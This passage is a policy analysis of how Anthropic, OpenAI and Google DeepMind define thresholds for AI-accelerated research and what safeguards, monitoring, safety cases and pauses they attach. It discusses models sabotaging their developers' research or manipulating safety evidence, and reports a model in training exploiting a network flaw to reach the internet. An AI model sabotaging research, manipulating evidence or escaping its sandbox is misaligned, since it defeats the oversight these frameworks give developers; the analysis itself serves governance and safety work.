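OpenAI has not claimed to have reached Critical. In a 2026 post on the risks of autonomous AI, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it stated that "fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today". Its tests seem to reflect the same view. The *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has separate sections on evaluations for Critical ability in biology and in cybersecurity. For self-improvement, it has sections on evaluations for High and on additional assessments, but none on evaluations for Critical.

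## Thresholds for the speed of AI progress

A pace threshold depends on how much faster AI progress has become, whether humans or AI systems do the research. Of the clauses in the three frameworks, pace thresholds come closest to the phrase "rapidly increasing quality" in Principle 22, which does not specify what rate is too fast. To set one, a developer must choose a unit of progress, a normal rate for comparison, and a multiple of that rate.

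Thresholds based on the speed of progress cover a danger that thresholds based on replacing human researchers can miss, because AI can advance faster than safeguards while people still do part of the research. But a developer can usually confirm a change in speed only after it has begun.

### Anthropic's first three versions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) set a threshold called AI R&D-5 for models that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is growth in training compute multiplied by growth in algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains its next model with four times as much compute, and better algorithms need only a third as much compute to get the same result, the effective scaling is 12-fold.

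In an appendix, Anthropic defined "dramatic" to mean that the world's most capable model would have to improve as much in one year as it had in an average two years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average yearly improvement by multiplying annual growth factors of 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for algorithmic efficiency, and 3 for improvements made after a model's initial training. The product is about 35, so two years of progress give 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

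That number is imprecise because the 3 was an informal estimate and squaring the product magnifies any error. If the true figure was 2, the threshold would have been about 550-fold, and if it was 4, about 2,200-fold. The calculation also treats 35-fold growth a year as normal, though it would be extraordinary in almost any other industry. If the normal rate is already too fast for safeguards, a threshold at twice that rate would be triggered too late.

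Anthropic described AI R&D-5 as a model's ability to cause acceleration, but the test in the appendix was only whether effective compute had grown, or would grow, by the stated amount, whatever the cause. If companies had suddenly bought far more chips, the leading model could have passed the 1,000-fold mark without any help from AI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) removed that ambiguity by setting the threshold at the point where a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The model itself had to cause the speedup, so a boom in chip purchases no longer counted. But Anthropic dropped the 35-fold figure and replaced effective compute with the looser term "AI progress", which could mean researchers' output or models' abilities.

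Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled that question in April in favour of the abilities of models. It set two conditions for a "dramatic acceleration":

- Anthropic observes or expects AI's aggregate capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant AI contributions to research.
- Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, so that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration.

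The April version also replaced the 2018–2024 average with an estimate of how fast AI would be improving now if it did not contribute to research. This made it clearer how to treat other causes of faster progress. If larger budgets had sped up progress since 2024, the new baseline would include that increase and the old one would not. But nobody can observe the new baseline, whereas the old one can be calculated from benchmark records.

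### Why doubling a ninefold rate gives 81

In a footnote, Anthropic illustrated what it means by doubling the rate of progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, effective scaling is 9-fold. Two such years would bring 81-fold scaling (9 × 9), so progress has doubled in speed when a single year brings that much.

A reader might expect the answer to be 18. But growth of this kind compounds, so the right comparison is between logarithms:

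pace = log(effective scaling this year) ÷ log(effective scaling in a baseline year)

By this calculation, 81-fold scaling would exactly double a company's rate of progress, while 18-fold scaling would make it only about 1.3 times as fast as before.

If computing power in this example keeps tripling each year, AI would have to triple the speed of algorithmic progress to double the speed of progress as a whole. To reach 81, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold in one year instead of 3-fold, which would ordinarily take three years. This is the relevant case for Anthropic's threshold, because Anthropic doesn't count a doubling that comes mainly from additional chips.

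The 9-fold rate is only an illustration. Since April the threshold has referred to capabilities, and effective compute is a proxy for them. A company that measures capabilities on an index would look for a doubling in the number of points gained per year. The two methods give the same result only if each 9-fold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points.

### Three things that can double

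A doubling of researchers' productivity is the easiest change to notice but the weakest evidence of faster progress. Researchers who write code twice as fast may spend the time they save waiting for chips to run their experiments. Anthropic warns in a footnote that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. For example, Anthropic's own staff estimated a 12-fold gain in productivity when, according to The Indian Express, METR measured a 1.9-fold rise in the rate of progress.

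Progress can also become twice as fast as it would be without AI. To measure this, Anthropic has to compare itself with an imaginary company that has the same staff, budget and chips but no AI to help with research. Anthropic can estimate that company's progress from surveys, experiments and older trends, but can't check the estimate directly.

Finally, a threshold can be set at twice the fastest sustained rate of past progress. A company can calculate that past rate from the scores of its earlier models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added this comparison in July and kept the existing comparison with the rate of progress without AI. It counts only past rates that lasted for at least three model generations, so one unusually good release does not set the baseline.

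The following cases use invented numbers. Rates are in index points gained per year, and the last two columns cover only the comparison of rates, not the cause of the acceleration.

| Case | Best sustained past rate | Present rate without AI | Actual present rate | Fast enough for RSP 3.1? | Fast enough for RSP 3.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers are twice as productive but short of chips | 10 | 10 | 13 | No | No |
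| AI holds up a slowing trend | 10 | 5 | 10 | Yes | No |
| The company buys many more chips and AI helps a little | 10 | 16 | 20 | No | No |
| AI doubles the pace | 10 | 10 | 20 | Yes | Yes |

Under RSP 3.4, the actual rate has to be at least twice the higher of the two baselines. In the case of the additional chips, progress is twice as fast as ever before, but most of the gain would have happened without AI.

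RSP 3.4 introduces an ambiguity. Anthropic compares progress with "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has observed "in the absence of significant AI contributions". The second phrase should apply to the first, so that the record comes from before AI made much difference. If AI-assisted periods could also set the record, progress might never reach the threshold. Progress that sped up by 80% every three generations would never be twice as fast as the previous record, but after four such steps it would be about ten times as fast as at the start.

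### Why a steady trend does not count

The July revision changes whether the threshold is met when AI offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose that without AI, the index's annual gain would fall from 10 points to 5 over four years as the easy discoveries run out, and AI makes up the difference each year. In year four, AI is doubling the rate of progress, but the index still gains 10 points.

Anthropic explained in its changelog that it would not consider the threshold crossed in such a case. If the slowdown keeps cancelling out the help from AI, there may be good reason to expect the trend to stay level, and the threshold is meant to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". Anthropic also admitted that the threshold had been hard to put into practice.

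This reasoning fits the purpose, but it depends on the slowdown continuing. Suppose that after year four the rate without AI stays at 5 points a year while AI's contribution keeps growing. The index gains 15 points in year five, three times what it would gain without AI, and 20 points in year six, four times what it would gain without AI. This case would have met the April comparison in year four, but it meets the July comparison only in year six, when AI accounts for three-quarters of all progress.

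Anthropic could act sooner, because it may declare the threshold met when it expects a doubling, before observing one. But recent forecasts of the pace have been too low. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

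Anthropic also set a stricter condition on further acceleration. In April it was enough that the trend "could lead" to further acceleration, the same words as in Principle 22, but since July Anthropic has required that this "seems likely". It must therefore judge whether research yields enough to sustain an acceleration, and published estimates of those returns are consistent with either answer.

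The July wording is better for identifying runaway acceleration, but the April wording is better as a warning. When AI produces half of a company's progress, people already have to check a lot of research they did not do, even if the trend looks steady. Anthropic could have kept the April comparison as an earlier threshold with lighter duties.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

The Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) includes a threshold for the speed of AI progress. A model reaches this threshold if it causes a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of this shorter time, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

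The 2024 baseline is fixed, so it will not rise as OpenAI's tools improve, and using it does not require imagining a company without AI. The unit of progress, a generational improvement, is much less clearly defined. OpenAI gives only a single example, and a company can divide the same progress into two large releases or six small ones.

OpenAI set this threshold because a major acceleration could make its current oversight insufficient to find and deal with new risks, including the risk of losing control of the AI system. This reason fits badly with the requirement that the acceleration last several months, because if oversight is already failing at five times the old pace, OpenAI most needs stronger safeguards during those months.

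Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has a Critical Capability Level called "ML R&D acceleration level 1". A model reaches this level once people have used the model to accelerate AI development, resulting in AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google does not give a number for this acceleration or specify which historical period it means. Even a highly capable new model therefore cannot reach this level before people have used it.

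Google expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into researchers' work, not from any single model. That is probably right, and it makes every pace threshold hard to apply, because the frameworks assign capability levels to models, but speed is a property of a whole research organisation. If a company doubles its pace with three models and a new set of tools, it is unclear which model has crossed the threshold.

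| Clause | What has to speed up | By how much | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 2.1 | Effective compute of the world's most capable model | Twice | The 2018–2024 average |
| Anthropic, RSP 3.0 | AI progress | Twice | Progress in 2018–2024 |
| Anthropic, RSP 3.1 | Aggregate AI capabilities | Twice | The expected rate without AI |
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | Aggregate AI capabilities | Twice | The expected rate without AI and the fastest sustained past rate |
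| OpenAI, Critical | Generations of models | Five times, for several months | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | AI progress | "Substantially" | Historical rates |

### Whether OpenAI's threshold comes too late

The May 2026 online essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's pace clause would take effect only after roughly three years' worth of progress. This estimate assumes that "several months" means six and that progress jumps from its 2024 pace to five times that pace, then stays there.

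On those assumptions the total is slightly lower. Six months at five times the 2024 pace would bring two and a half years of progress. Half a year of that would have happened anyway, so the acceleration adds two years. In OpenAI's own units, the six months would cover six and a half model generations of four weeks each. At the 9-fold annual rate in Anthropic's example, two and a half years of progress amounts to 243-fold effective scaling.

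The result depends heavily on what "several" means. If it means three months, the total is 15 months of progress. To reach three years of progress, the fivefold pace would have to last a little over seven months.

The essay acknowledges that assuming a sudden jump probably understates the total. If the pace instead doubles every six months, it reaches five times the 2024 level after about 14 months. Six months later, it is ten times as fast as in 2024. In those 20 months, the company makes as much progress as it would in about six and a half years at the 2024 pace. A threshold at twice the 2024 pace would have taken effect 14 months earlier.

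OpenAI calls the "sustainably" clause a lagging indicator, so it apparently expects to look back at progress that has already happened. This weakens one possible reply, that "sustainably" refers to whether the pace can last, which OpenAI could judge before several months had gone by.

The other reply is that OpenAI's leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, should appear first. The essay argues that this indicator would also come too late, because it requires a model to be better than the best human researchers. It might also not appear in time, because AI that instantly did 80% of the work would make research five times as fast without being a superhuman scientist. The objection is therefore sound, although "three years" is rounded up.

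The essay is less convincing when it suggests that a fivefold acceleration might be too small to measure reliably. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that algorithmic efficiency in a model's initial training doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months. Even starting from the slow end of that range, a fivefold acceleration would mean a doubling every 2.9 months, well outside it. A twofold acceleration, which is Anthropic's threshold, would mean a doubling about every seven months. That is within the range, so by this measure a twofold acceleration could go undetected.

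Measuring the rate of progress is still a problem for OpenAI. Epoch's range leaves out later stages of training, where measurements are less precise and where the essay places most of the recent gains. A rate is also harder to estimate over a few months than over several years. The choice between a multiple of two and five is partly a trade-off, because the lower multiple would give an earlier warning but more false alarms.

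### Earlier warning signs

Developers could set a lower multiple as a warning level. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR published its findings. A warning level of 1.5 would have given the company at least six weeks to prepare, which is useful but not long enough to build new security systems.

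A developer could also track algorithmic progress separately from computing power. In Anthropic's example, if algorithmic progress doubled in speed while computing power kept tripling each year, efficiency would grow 9-fold a year and effective scaling would grow 27-fold, making overall progress only 1.5 times as fast as the baseline. A trigger for doubled algorithmic progress would therefore take effect well before one for doubled overall progress. Tracking algorithmic progress is difficult, however, because estimates of algorithmic efficiency are highly uncertain.

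Any measure of the speed of progress should include unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The scores of unreleased models rule out that explanation. A company that waits for a release before updating its estimate has less warning, and outsiders who rely on public models may miss the change altogether.

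The share of research that AI carries out could provide a warning before the pace of AI progress changes. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale used in Anthropic's research automation index, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. By August 2026, more than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people and can do large parts of a task under close direction. None was at AL5. Anthropic could require a review when half the work reaches AL4, where AI leads under supervision, or when any area reaches AL5.

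The company can update this kind of trigger every month and doesn't have to estimate what would have happened without AI. But AI could lead many minor projects without speeding up the company, so the index is better for deciding when to investigate further than for deciding whether an acceleration has begun.

The essay on OpenAI proposes stopping development when a model's time horizon, as defined by METR, passes two months. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the essay, a good researcher needs roughly two months to write a paper that NeurIPS accepts. In May, the essay estimated that this threshold would leave about two years to prepare if the horizon kept doubling every three and a half months.

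The two-month threshold is arbitrary, as the essay admits, but it is specific enough that evaluators could test a model against it before a company used the model for research. This would be hard in practice because METR would need many tasks that take skilled people two months each, and enough people to do them for comparison. With only a handful of tasks, one or two lucky successes could put a model over the threshold.

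Google DeepMind's alert thresholds already give it a general early warning. Google says it may test more often, or adjust these thresholds, if the rate of progress makes its safety margin too small. Other developers should do the same, because a six-month gap between assessments covers a year's worth of progress at twice the normal pace, and two and a half years' worth at five times the pace.

Signs other than speed could also show that people are losing control of research. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed international technical standards that would include shared measurements of progress towards recursive self-improvement, along with rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the company worries that people may have to supervise research they can no longer understand.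 This could happen even at the normal pace of progress. A developer could test for it by asking its researchers to explain why an AI-designed training method works before they use it on a larger model.

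## What a crossed threshold requires of the developer

Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" but doesn't specify any. Between them, the three frameworks list five kinds of measures for AI that can automate or accelerate AI research: protecting the model's weights, monitoring the company's own use of the model, gathering evidence about the model's aims, publishing the findings, and delaying or halting work.

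Securing a model's weights stops a thief from using the model to set up an automated research laboratory, but it does not stop the model from sabotaging its own developer's research. Monitoring and evidence about the model's aims address that risk. Publication lets outsiders object if the company gives them enough detail. Only a delay gives the developer more time, which it would lack if progress were accelerating.

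The table compares Anthropic's rules of May 2025 (RSP 2.2) and July 2026 (RSP 3.4) with the latest known thresholds of the other two companies. "None listed" means the company attaches no such measure to the threshold, though its general rules may still apply.

| Threshold | Weights | Internal use | Model's aims | Publication | Delay or halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (RSP 2.2) | Security against most non-state attackers | Monitoring, where relevant to the case on aims | A written case that the risk from misaligned goals is acceptable | Summaries of its reports at release | Pause training until security is in place |
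| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (RSP 2.2) | Security against state attackers, at least | As above | A similar case expected | As above | General promise not to train without safeguards |
| Anthropic, company plan (RSP 3.4) | Research into much stronger security | Central records of all critical development work | Regular alignment assessments | A Risk Report every three to six months | Only under conditions about competitors |
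| Anthropic, advice to the industry (RSP 3.4) | Roughly RAND level 4 | Controls on every insider, including the chief executive | A strong argument that the model is unlikely to cause catastrophe by itself | None listed | None listed |
| OpenAI, High | A list of security practices | None listed | None listed | Test results and safeguards at major releases | No release without safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | As above | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
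| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | RAND level 3 recommended | Part of a safety case | Part of a safety case | Aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks | No release or high-risk internal use before approval |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | RAND level 4 recommended | As above | As above | As above | As above |

### Anthropic's rules before February 2026

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job had to have ASL-3 security. Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level.

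ASL-3 security had to protect the weights from criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, but not from state hackers who targeted Anthropic specifically. In May 2025 Anthropic also dropped the requirement to protect against employees with access to the systems that process the weights. The company explained that the danger at this threshold generally came from a model sabotaging the company from within, and did not depend on theft. It expected to need 5 to 10% of its employees for security and related work.

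That explanation is reasonable, but it means the security standard did little about the main danger. The measure that addressed it was the affirmative case, which required Anthropic to show that the risk was acceptable, not just report that its tests had found no problem. However, Anthropic did not define "acceptable", and its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decisions.

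If Anthropic could not meet the security standard at once, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until it met the standard.

A weak affirmative case carried no equally clear penalty. Anthropic stated in a footnote that ASL-3 security alone was enough for training to continue. If the company had secured its weights but could not explain why its model would not sabotage the next one, the pause clause would not have stopped it from training that next model. But Anthropic's general promise not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards arguably would have.

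For AI R&D-5, the threshold for dramatic acceleration, Anthropic required at least security against state attackers and expected to need more. It never worked out that standard in detail. When it replaced the policy in February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its levels above ASL-3 were still largely undefined.

### Company plans and advice to the industry

In RSP 3.4, Anthropic lists two sets of measures for automated research, one of which is its plan for itself. That plan includes ambitious security research, regular assessments of its models' alignment, better internal testing of its defences against misuse, and central records of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic also promises to report on its progress.

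The other set is advice to the whole industry, and it is much more demanding. A developer should be able to argue strongly that neither its own staff, including the chief executive, nor even a team backed by a leading state could steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and treat its evidence with suspicion, because an AI this capable may have done much of the analysis and could have manipulated it.

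That last point is an important improvement on the 2025 affirmative case, because a developer whose models write the safety analysis cannot rely on that analysis as it ordinarily would. But Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard alone.

Very little of Anthropic's own plan depends on the threshold. Its goals come from a public roadmap with target dates, and it pursues them whether or not a model has crossed the threshold. It describes them as public goals rather than "hard commitments". According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed one of them on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to look for ways around its safeguards and compared the results with those of outside researchers who had competed for rewards. This was an achievement, but the comparison concerned safeguards against biological weapons and did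 not make it easier to know whether a model would sabotage AI research.

Crossing the threshold mainly changes two things for Anthropic. It must get an external review of any Risk Report that leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the threshold. It also becomes subject to commitments that depend on what its competitors are doing.

| Situation when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model over the threshold | What Anthropic promises |
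|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor is close, and at least one of them lacks strong protections | No promise to delay |
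| It cannot tell which situation applies | To use its best judgement |

The third situation most resembles a race, and a promise to delay would disadvantage Anthropic most there. Even if Anthropic were in the lead, it might not have to wait until its safeguards were adequate. If it needed nine months to contain the risk and had a four-month lead, it would have to wait only while the lead was still significant, and could then continue development with its safeguards less than half finished. Under RSP 2.2, if Anthropic had needed nine months to secure its weights and had no adequate temporary measures, it would have had to pause for all nine.

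Anthropic softened this slightly in April 2026, when its policy began to state that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. If it decides to go ahead mainly because its competitors are just as dangerous, the Risk Report must be approved by both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company. Anthropic must also describe the competition and its own efforts to encourage regulation. It can still go ahead under these conditions, but it would be harder to do so quietly.

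### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective-action problem, in which each developer's restraint does little good unless the others join in. It argues that if one company paused while the rest went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models.

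In announcing the change, Anthropic said the old thresholds had not worked as it had hoped. It had expected a crossed threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models had approached thresholds without clearly passing them, which gave it only a weak case, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic also thought one company might be unable to reach the highest security levels alone. RAND considers security level 5, which is meant to stop the most determined attacks by the most capable states, currently out of reach without help from national security agencies.

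The strength of the collective-action argument depends on how competitors respond. Suppose three developers each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If one pauses and the others' risk stays the same, the total falls from three points to two. The pause would make the world less safe only if it raised the risk from each of the others by more than half a point. That could happen if they took over the paused company's customers and staff and had much weaker safeguards. It is less likely if the paused company was in the lead, because its competitors would have less reason to hurry. Anthropic accepts part of this point when it promises to delay while it has a significant lead.

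The argument that the required security is impossible is weaker for AI research than for other threats. AI R&D-4 required only an affirmative case and ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had put in place for its most capable models in May 2025. Neither needed RAND level 5 security or a competitor's cooperation. AI R&D-5 did require protection against states, but in the 2025 policy Anthropic had described the required safeguards as achievable with enough investment and planning.

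RSP 2.2 already said that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to admit how dangerous AI had become, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Without such a competitor, it had to stop. The February 2026 revision reversed this default, so Anthropic may now continue unless its competitors' position obliges it to stop.

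Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that the situation it fears, where it pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". Preparing for that situation was sensible, but the company gave up the general promise before anyone had seen how competitors would respond to a pause.

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, included the change in a list of complaints about Anthropic. He objected that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). A month later, the Future of Life Institute similarly complained about the loss of "key tripwires". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin by listing costly decisions the company had made, including delaying the release of Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that they were costly.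 These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes put safety first, but they do not replace a promise, because outsiders cannot know in advance when it will do so again.

A better defence of the new policy is that a company should not make a promise it will probably break under pressure, and Anthropic's board could have rewritten the old policy at any time. An automatic pause also gives the company a reason to decide that a model falls just short of the threshold. Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, depended largely on a survey of 16 employees. Without an automatic pause, Anthropic may be more willing to admit that a model has crossed the threshold.

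On balance, the collective-action problem justifies an exit like the one in RSP 2.2, but not reversing the default. A developer could keep the duty to pause and state publicly which acts by competitors would release it. Competitors would then know what they would have to do to keep the pause going.

### OpenAI's two levels

For a model that reaches the High threshold in self-improvement, OpenAI lists only one specific requirement, a set of security controls. These include strict limits on who can access a model, approval by several people for changes to critical systems, round-the-clock monitoring for intruders, and regular outside audits. Most of these are good practice at any large technology company. OpenAI does not specify which attackers the controls must stop, so they are hard to compare with Anthropic's ASL-3 or RAND's levels.

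The cybersecurity threshold at the same level has more requirements. OpenAI must protect a model that reaches it against misuse before releasing the model, and must have safeguards against misalignment before using the model on a large scale inside the company. The framework does not list the second requirement for self-improvement, though a model that helps design its successors seems to need those safeguards at least as much. Another provision in the framework partly fills this gap. If a model at High in any category can also carry out a long attack without direction, OpenAI may require a report on its safeguards against misalignment, but does not have to.

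OpenAI describes High as a preparatory stage, by which it should have made "significant progress" on the safety research, operations and security it will need at Critical. It doesn't define how much progress is significant, so it could comply even if the work had barely begun when a model reached High. Reaching High for self-improvement, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in November 2026, adds little because OpenAI already requires the same security controls for every model at High in cybersecurity.

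The rule for Critical is much stricter. OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, and it must also halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the only clause in the latest known versions of the three frameworks that calls for an immediate halt when a model crosses an AI research threshold.

It is uncertain how long the halt would last, because in April 2025 OpenAI had not written the standard that would end it, though it expected to do so before any model reached Critical. Until the standard exists, the clause gives OpenAI a strong reason to write it quickly but none to make it demanding. The general requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk offers some protection against a weak standard, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether safeguards meet that requirement, subject to the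 board.

OpenAI may also lower its requirements at either level if a competitor releases a model of the same kind without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. The last condition is useful but limited, because a company could be more careful than its competitor and still be reckless.

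### The summer of 2026

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical rule in August 2026, to a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, and that it paused only the internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, but many other tasks were still on hold.

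This may have been consistent with the framework, since OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was at Critical and was still writing the missing requirements. But in practice, "halt further development" meant continuing any work that already met rules the company had just written. If OpenAI treats self-improvement the same way, a model could keep helping with AI research in approved environments while the company decides what a Critical standard should be.

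OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to both Astra and the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It also isolated the systems that run code written by models, cut riskier work off from the internet, and began to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training.

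OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before the attack, it had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. It now requires automated monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools, and whenever anyone uses Astra with tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Few of the other measures in the three frameworks have a published cost.

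In the same announcement, OpenAI said it planned to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called the company's main security document. OpenAI said it wanted to combine the new safeguards across training and release and needed an approach beyond the current framework. This amounts to an admission that its April 2025 rules, which focus on the period before release, were too narrow for models that could do damage during training.

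Despite the new measures, on 20 September a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a more orderly system, in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI now also prepares safety cases (structured arguments that the risk is acceptable) and monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

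These rules cover much of what the High level for self-improvement leaves out. A model that does AI research inside OpenAI almost always uses tools, so it is now monitored whatever its official level. But OpenAI introduced the rules in response to cyberattacks and escapes, and it is unclear whether crossing a self-improvement threshold would make any of them stricter.

### Google DeepMind's security levels and safety cases

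Google DeepMind matches each of its AI research thresholds to a level on RAND's security scale. It recommends level 3 for a model that people have used to accelerate AI progress substantially. Level 3 generally means that nobody can access the weights alone and that the company has made its systems harder to break into. Google DeepMind recommends level 4 for a model that can replace a team of researchers. Level 4 adds measures such as isolating the weights and better protecting the data centres.

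The company sets a lower level for acceleration because it expects acceleration to come from several models working together with researchers' tools. A thief who took one model's weights would get only part of that system, but would get nearly all of what was needed if the model could do the research by itself and the thief had enough computing power.

Google DeepMind's security levels are clearer than OpenAI's list, but they are only recommendations. The company can accept a lower level if it judges the security adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers use for models with similar abilities. If the only comparable model elsewhere had level 2 security, Google DeepMind could keep its own at level 2. Unlike OpenAI, it would not have to announce this or keep its security stronger than the competitor's. It can also publish the weights, which ends their protection, if it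 decides that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Its rules for using a model are stricter. Before it releases a model that has reached an AI research threshold, or begins any high-risk internal deployment of one, it must write a safety case, and the responsible body within the company must find the remaining risk acceptable. For weapons and cyberattacks, it requires this only before a release, because there it worries mainly about outside users. A model that does AI research could cause harm even if it is used only inside the company.

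The safety case covers how likely the model is to act against its developers' intentions, whether it could get around its safeguards, and any incidents so far. Google DeepMind has also set a lower threshold, which a model reaches when it has enough stealth and situational awareness that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company then periodically assesses the risk from using the model internally, and adds monitoring if it finds the risk unacceptable. A model could reach this threshold well before it could replace a team of researchers, so the company may have some experience of judging such risks before a model can replace a team.

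However, Google DeepMind does not require a safety case for "further development", so it could keep training a model that had reached the automation level, with security as the only condition. The distinction between development and deployment makes sense for most dangers but is hard to draw for self-improvement, because a company that uses one model to design the next is deploying the first and developing the second. Large-scale AI research, the most dangerous use of the model, would need a safety case if Google DeepMind treats it as a high-risk internal deployment, but not if it treats it as further development.

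### What competitors have done so far

All three companies can relax their measures or avoid a delay in response to competitors' actions. The events of 2026 are a first, limited test of whether they need to. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and stopped more of it for 11 days in September. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and described the decision as independent of any security incident. Neither company waited for a competitor to promise the same.

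Developers can therefore tolerate delays of a few weeks. These delays are weaker evidence that they could tolerate a pause of a year or an indefinite one, during which a competitor could gain a lasting lead. OpenAI complained that its pause weakened its competitive position and that it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. It proposed requiring all developers to show adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a shared limit, but did not say who would enforce this.

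### Which measures are strict

A measure should count as strict if the developer has described it clearly enough for someone to tell whether it is in place, and must stop some activity when it is not. Publishing a Risk Report does not meet the second condition, because Anthropic can publish a long, candid and alarming report and still go ahead. The report may be the most useful thing the company does for outsiders, but it is not a control measure in the sense of Principle 22.

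Anthropic's 2025 security rule was strict. It named the attackers Anthropic had to keep out and required the company to pause training, or even delete the weights, if it could not. Anthropic's current plan for automated research is broader and in some ways better thought out, particularly on sabotage and manipulated evidence. But Anthropic does not have to stop anything if it misses one of the plan's goals, and it promises to delay only in situations it may be unable to recognise. The industry-wide advice is strict on paper, but nobody enforces it.

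Google DeepMind's security levels are specific but optional. Its approval rule for high-risk internal use is closer to strict, because the company may not begin such use without a safety case, although it judges the case itself. OpenAI's Critical rule imposes the strongest consequence but specifies the least. Its High level for self-improvement is not strict, since it requires little beyond the security a careful company would have anyway.

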